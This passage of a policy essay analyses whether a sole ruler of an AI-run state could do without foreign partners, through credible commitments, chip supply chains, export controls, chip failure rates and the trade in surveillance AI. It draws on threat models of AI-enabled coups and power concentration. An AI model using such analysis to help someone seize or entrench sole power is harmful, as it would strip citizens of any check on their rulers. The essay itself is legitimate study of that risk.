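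Critics doubt that audience costs matter much even in democracies. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders avoid threats that would commit them to act, and that voters care more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that the standard datasets included many disputes in which nobody had made a clear threat. When they used better data, democracies' threats were no more effective than other states'. If these critics are right, a solo ruler would lose less credibility from having no domestic audience than Weeks's results suggest. The research also mostly covers threats made in a crisis, and a promise to repay a loan or respect a border may work differently.

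Borrowing is closer to what a solo ruler would need. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's government could borrow far more after 1688 because Parliament could now stop the king from cheating his lenders. The government's debt grew from about £1 million to almost £17 million in nine years. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that the government kept paying high interest for decades, so lenders evidently did not treat a parliament as an immediate guarantee of repayment. They also found that wars affected the interest rate more than the new institutions did.

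A long-lived dictator may have one advantage over elected governments, since an election can bring in a government that dislikes its predecessor's promises. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to fight for their allies when war came. In Tuvalu, however, the prime minister who signed the treaty with Australia lost his seat in parliament two months later, and the next government still brought the treaty into force. A solo ruler would not face elections, but their treaties might not survive their death.

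Rulers without domestic checks can still make their promises believable by giving something up in advance. Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, agreed in 2003 to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Libya put the money in an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, so nobody had to trust Gaddafi to pay later. The families were to receive it in instalments as the United Nations and the United States lifted their sanctions. A solo ruler could likewise leave collateral abroad, accept foreign arbitration or let inspectors in.

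AI might give a ruler another way to make promises believable. Some legal scholars have proposed AI agents that refuse orders to break a treaty. If a ruler's border drones refused such orders, and a neighbour's engineers could check them, the neighbour might trust them more than a human general's word. But the ruler could replace the software after the engineers had left. To prevent that, the ruler would have to give the neighbour lasting control over part of the state's forces. Few rulers would accept this, and one who gave up too much control could put the country's legal independence in doubt.

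## How far AI would reduce a ruler's need for other states

A solo ruler whom nobody trusts might try to manage without foreign partners. Advanced AI could make that easier, because machines that do most of a country's work might also make much of what it now buys abroad. But the machines contain chips and metals from many countries, and no country makes the most advanced chips by itself.

### The argument for self-sufficiency

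Most of this argument comes from Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, although the report is mainly about a ruler's dependence on people at home. Governments funded by oil tend to become less accountable because they don't need their citizens' taxes. The report suggested that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. It estimated that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if each needed no more computing power than a human brain. Robots would do the physical work. The report cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once mass-produced.

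Countries import many goods because foreigners make them better or more cheaply. A country with cheap, skilled robots could make more of these goods itself, and it might also need fewer foreign loans. Robots could not supply an ore that the country lacks, though they might make poorer deposits worth mining.

AI could also reduce a ruler's need for military protection from other states. Forethought expected that AI could put more labour into military research than the whole world does today. In one of its scenarios, a company builds factories and general-purpose robots, then orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. A ruler with such an industry might deter invasion as North Korea does, but without needing a friendly great power next door.

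American export policy is based on the idea that a country's dependence on foreign suppliers is hard to escape. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer from early 2025, calls this the "chokepoint theory". Companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the most advanced steps in making chips. If they all refuse to sell, a country cannot easily catch up, even if its government spends heavily on a domestic industry. American officials were thinking of China, which has far more engineers and factories than most solo rulers would have.

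The two sides disagree mainly about timing. A sufficiently capable AI system could probably design any machine that people have designed. Building the machine would take longer, because chip factories need tools that only other specialised factories can make. In the meantime, the ruler would have to keep order with the hardware already in the country.

### Where advanced chips come from

The table shows the main steps in making AI chips and some of the largest companies at each, based on the primer's list.

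| What a country needs | Leading companies |
|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia (United States) designs them and TSMC (Taiwan) makes them |
| Fast memory | Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States) |
| Machines that make chips | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States), Nikon (Japan) |
| Equipment to inspect and maintain factories | KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |

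China has its own companies at several of these steps, including Huawei in chips and CXMT in memory. But only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. ASML in turn depends on two German companies, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers.

The United States began restricting China's access to this supply chain in October 2022, and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Under guidance from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company operates elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the department added limits on sales to data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new rule also requires licences for sales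 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Companies have 90 days to get these licences. The rule is meant to stop foreign buyers from using restricted chips remotely, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

The United States has arms embargoes on more than 20 countries. If it added an AI-run state to that list, the ruler would lose easy access to advanced chips, whether or not other states still recognized the government. China's government has full recognition and a permanent seat on the Security Council, but Chinese companies are still subject to American chip restrictions.

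States can also exert control by restricting repairs. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from servicing chip-making machines in China as well as selling them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing would gradually make the machines a factory already has less useful.

The United States depends on China in turn. China produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on selling such goods to American military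 users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Export controls do leak. Johnson cites reports that a Chinese company, Megaspeed, was involved in deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The controls have not stopped Chinese progress either. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC surprised foreign experts by producing a 7-nanometre chip. According to the primer, TSMC had started making such chips five years earlier, and Chinese factories struggled to produce them in quantity. China's experience gives some support to each side. A large, determined state can replace foreign technology, but doing so takes years, and foreign suppliers keep improving in the meantime.

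### A stock of chips with no replacements

How long could a ruler keep going if deliveries stopped? AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips designed for the kind of arithmetic they use. Suppose a solo ruler has 100,000 of them when the supply ends, and that a constant share *f* fails for good each year. The number still working after *t* years is:

**N(t) = 100,000 × (1 − f)^t**

*f* is hard to estimate. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 AI chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips failing each year. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the share lost permanently may be lower.

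Older data suggest a lower rate. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical paper on hardware failure, analyses 19,319 accelerators from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of these, 4,220 had a serious failure, either a lost connection or a memory error the chip could not correct. If each chip served for about six years, the yearly failure rate was about 4 per cent.

Failures could also be far more common. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2 to 5 per cent a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. IBM could normally expect to get the equipment back, but a ruler whose vendor had stopped helping could not, so the last column of the table treats failures at 2 per cent a month as permanent.

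| Time since deliveries stopped | 4% fail each year | 9% fail each year | 2% fail each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96,000 | 91,000 | 78,500 |
| 3 years | 88,500 | 75,400 | 48,300 |
| 5 years | 81,500 | 62,400 | 29,800 |

At a loss of 9 per cent a year, the ruler would still have more than three-fifths of the chips after five years. In a large system, some of these would have to be kept as spares to take over when others failed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui 2025) projects, from two and a half years of error records from an American research computer, that large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity for this purpose.

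AI chips probably last longer than three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim that they last three years at most to a social media post quoting an anonymous Google engineer, and cites better evidence for longer lives. In the best-cooled part of the Titan supercomputer, more than 95 per cent of the chips survived for three years, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server using Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. Companies often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A ruler who could not buy newer ones would keep the old ones running. Iran similarly kept some of the 79 American F-14 fighters it received before its 1979 revolution flying for decades after the United States cut off spare parts, partly by stripping others.

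Better software could more than make up for the lost chips. If each chip does a share *g* more useful work every year, total capacity, measured in original chips, is:

**C(t) = 100,000 × (1 − f)^t × (1 + g)^t**

Capacity stays level when the yearly improvement in software efficiency, *g*, equals *f* / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of chips that fail each year. If 9 per cent of chips failed each year, software would have to improve by 9.9 per cent a year, or by about 27 per cent at IBM's lower rate. Past gains have been much larger. Anson Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If software efficiency only doubled each year, the 62,400 chips left after five years could do the work of about 2 million of the original ones. If it improved by 20 per cent a year, they could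 do the work of about 155,000.

An isolated state might not achieve such gains by itself, since many past improvements came from experiments that used ever more chips. It could copy methods published abroad, but its rivals would have them too. Suppose a rival's stock of chips grows by half each year while the ruler's shrinks by 9 per cent, and both use the same software. After five years, the ratio of the ruler's computing power to the rival's would have fallen to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

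A cut-off in chip supplies would have little effect on the ruler's police for several years, because watching the same population takes no more computing power than before. It would damage military deterrence much sooner, because deterrence depends on how the ruler's weapons compare with those of other countries. Unless the ruler could soon make advanced chips at home, the weapons would fall behind. This is a serious weakness in the idea that advanced weapons would let a ruler ignore the outside world.

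Drones and robots would wear out faster than chips in a data centre. Their batteries lose capacity with use, and war uses up drones even faster. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Most of the world's battery cells and drone-motor magnets come from China.

### The trade in surveillance AI

Rulers already buy some of their tools of control abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which concentrates on facial recognition, provides the best evidence. It combines sales from a Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance with others found on company websites and in news coverage. It counts 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with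 215.

China exports a great deal of everything, so the raw count could mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robots and genetic technology. China's advantage over other exporters in the likelihood of selling to a given country was about 47 percentage points larger for surveillance AI than for the other goods. Compared with its sales of those goods, China was also 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales showed no clear tilt toward either group.

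Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when unrest rose, which is the most useful result for judging a solo ruler's position. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) went with a 7-percentage-point higher chance of buying in the same year, or 9 to 10 points after allowing for trends, trade and national income. The study found no such rise in the two years before or after the unrest, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, which suggests that the buyers were strengthening their security forces generally.

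It is less clear whether the purchases worked. Among the countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during periods of unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 that bought less. These numbers are small, and a ruler determined to keep power might both buy cameras and rig elections, so the cameras may not explain the difference. The study also relies on announced deals and has prices for only about 5 per cent of them.

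These results suggest that rulers buy from abroad when they are in trouble, which is when a refusal would hurt most. But a solo ruler could choose among many sellers. Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data had announced a ban on such sales, and those bans differed in scope. Capable AI models have also become free to download since 2021, so an embargo on software would probably achieve less than one on chips or cameras.

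### Three rulers compared

A solo ruler's dependence on other countries would vary with the country they ruled. The times in the table are rough judgements that assume no large stockpiles.

| Country | Outside goods still needed | Who could withhold them | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI power | Chip-making machines, some chips and memory, some minerals | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the rival AI power | Months for new chip production; five years or more for policing |
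| A middle-sized state with some industry | Advanced chips, drone parts, chip-making machines | The United States and its allies; China | Months for drone parts; one to three years for military strength |
| A small importing state | Almost all hardware and repairs, and often fuel and the AI service itself | One foreign company or government; neighbours on its trade routes | The same day for rented AI; weeks for fuel; months for repairs |

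The ruler of a leading AI power would have the best chance of becoming self-sufficient. An American ruler would control Nvidia, the main design software companies and a TSMC factory in Arizona that already makes some advanced chips. A Chinese ruler would control most of the minerals and the world's largest drone industry. Each would start with a huge stock of chips and might use AI to build whatever was missing more quickly. If Forethought is right about how fast AI could advance weapons and industry, such a ruler might stop needing most foreign suppliers before those chips wore out.

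Such a ruler could also try to take a supplier's factories by force, but this would probably fail, since an army could not make foreign companies keep supplying them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's factories in Taiwan inoperable because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for chemicals, spare parts and software.

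Brazil's economy resembles that of the middle-sized state. It builds airliners, exports oil and grows far more food than it needs, but it imports advanced chips and is one of the five countries for which American exporters now need new licences. A ruler of such a country could feed the population and make simple drones, but isolation might weaken the country's armed forces, as it did apartheid South Africa's. After the Security Council imposed a binding arms embargo in 1977, South Africa built its own artillery and armoured vehicles, some of them very good. But it never replaced its ageing fighters with modern ones, and by 1988 Soviet-made MiG-23s outclassed them in Angola. The embargo took about ten years to have its clearest effect, which was on the most complex weapons, and the government kept control at home throughout.

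A small importer would have much less time. If its police systems ran on a foreign company's computers, the company could shut them down in an afternoon. Even with its own data centre, the ruler would need power. A hundred thousand modern accelerators use roughly 150 megawatts, more than some poor countries can spare, and imported fuel may cross a neighbour's territory. Repairs would soon become a problem too. In early 2021, the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction passed on a military assessment that none of the Afghan air force's aircraft could stay fit for combat for more than a few months without foreign contractors. The contractors left that summer and many aircraft were soon unusable, which was one of many reasons the republic fell in August.

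Automation could make a small state more dependent on outsiders. Human police officers can work for weeks without spare parts or a software licence. A ruler who replaced them with machines would need the supplier's continued cooperation, and if the supplier had enough control, the country's independence might even be in doubt.

### Would other states refuse to deal with such a ruler?

All of this assumes that suppliers would want to refuse, and many would have reasons not to. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and IO+ estimates that the proposed US MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that the bill would speed up China's development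 of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML would lose money under the bill, so Dassen is not neutral, but his warning is plausible. Governments considering an embargo on an AI-run state would hear the same warning from their own exporters.

The American controls show that governments will sometimes accept such costs. Washington has given up sales by some of its largest companies and persuaded several allies to restrict theirs. According to the primer, political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that this is worthwhile unless AI changes society greatly within ten years. Otherwise, he thinks, the controls will split supply chains and antagonise China for little benefit. Governments would disagree in a similar way over a solo ruler. Those that expected AI to make the ruler self-sufficient would want to cut off supplies early,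 while the ruler still needed them, but others could keep selling and wait.

A weak neighbour might keep trading because it feared the ruler's drones, while a stronger country might respond to the same fear by restricting exports, as the United States has done with China. Countries would be most likely to unite against the ruler if several of them felt threatened at once and each controlled something the ruler needed.

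Some foreign leaders might want to copy the ruler. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts at home. An AI-run state could likewise test its systems on its own population and then sell them, which would earn foreign money and give the buyers a reason to keep dealing with the ruler. But a leader who bought an automated police force from another ruler could not be sure whose orders it would follow in a crisis.

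Complete refusal is therefore unlikely, at least while the ruler has something to sell. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States and China met in Shenzhen even though each country was restricting the other's access to important technology. The disputes over AI chips remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that, days before the meeting, the United States had widened its chip controls and China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate. Five days after the meeting, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban for two months. Each government kept up most trade and held back a few goods that the other could not easily replace.

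An AI-run state might suffer more from this kind of narrow restriction than an ordinary country. China can allow gallium sales to American factories while banning them to the American military, because the two are separate buyers. In an AI-run state, one person would command the factories, the police and the army, and could move chips from a hospital to a drone base overnight. An export official would have little reason to believe the ruler's promises about who would use them.
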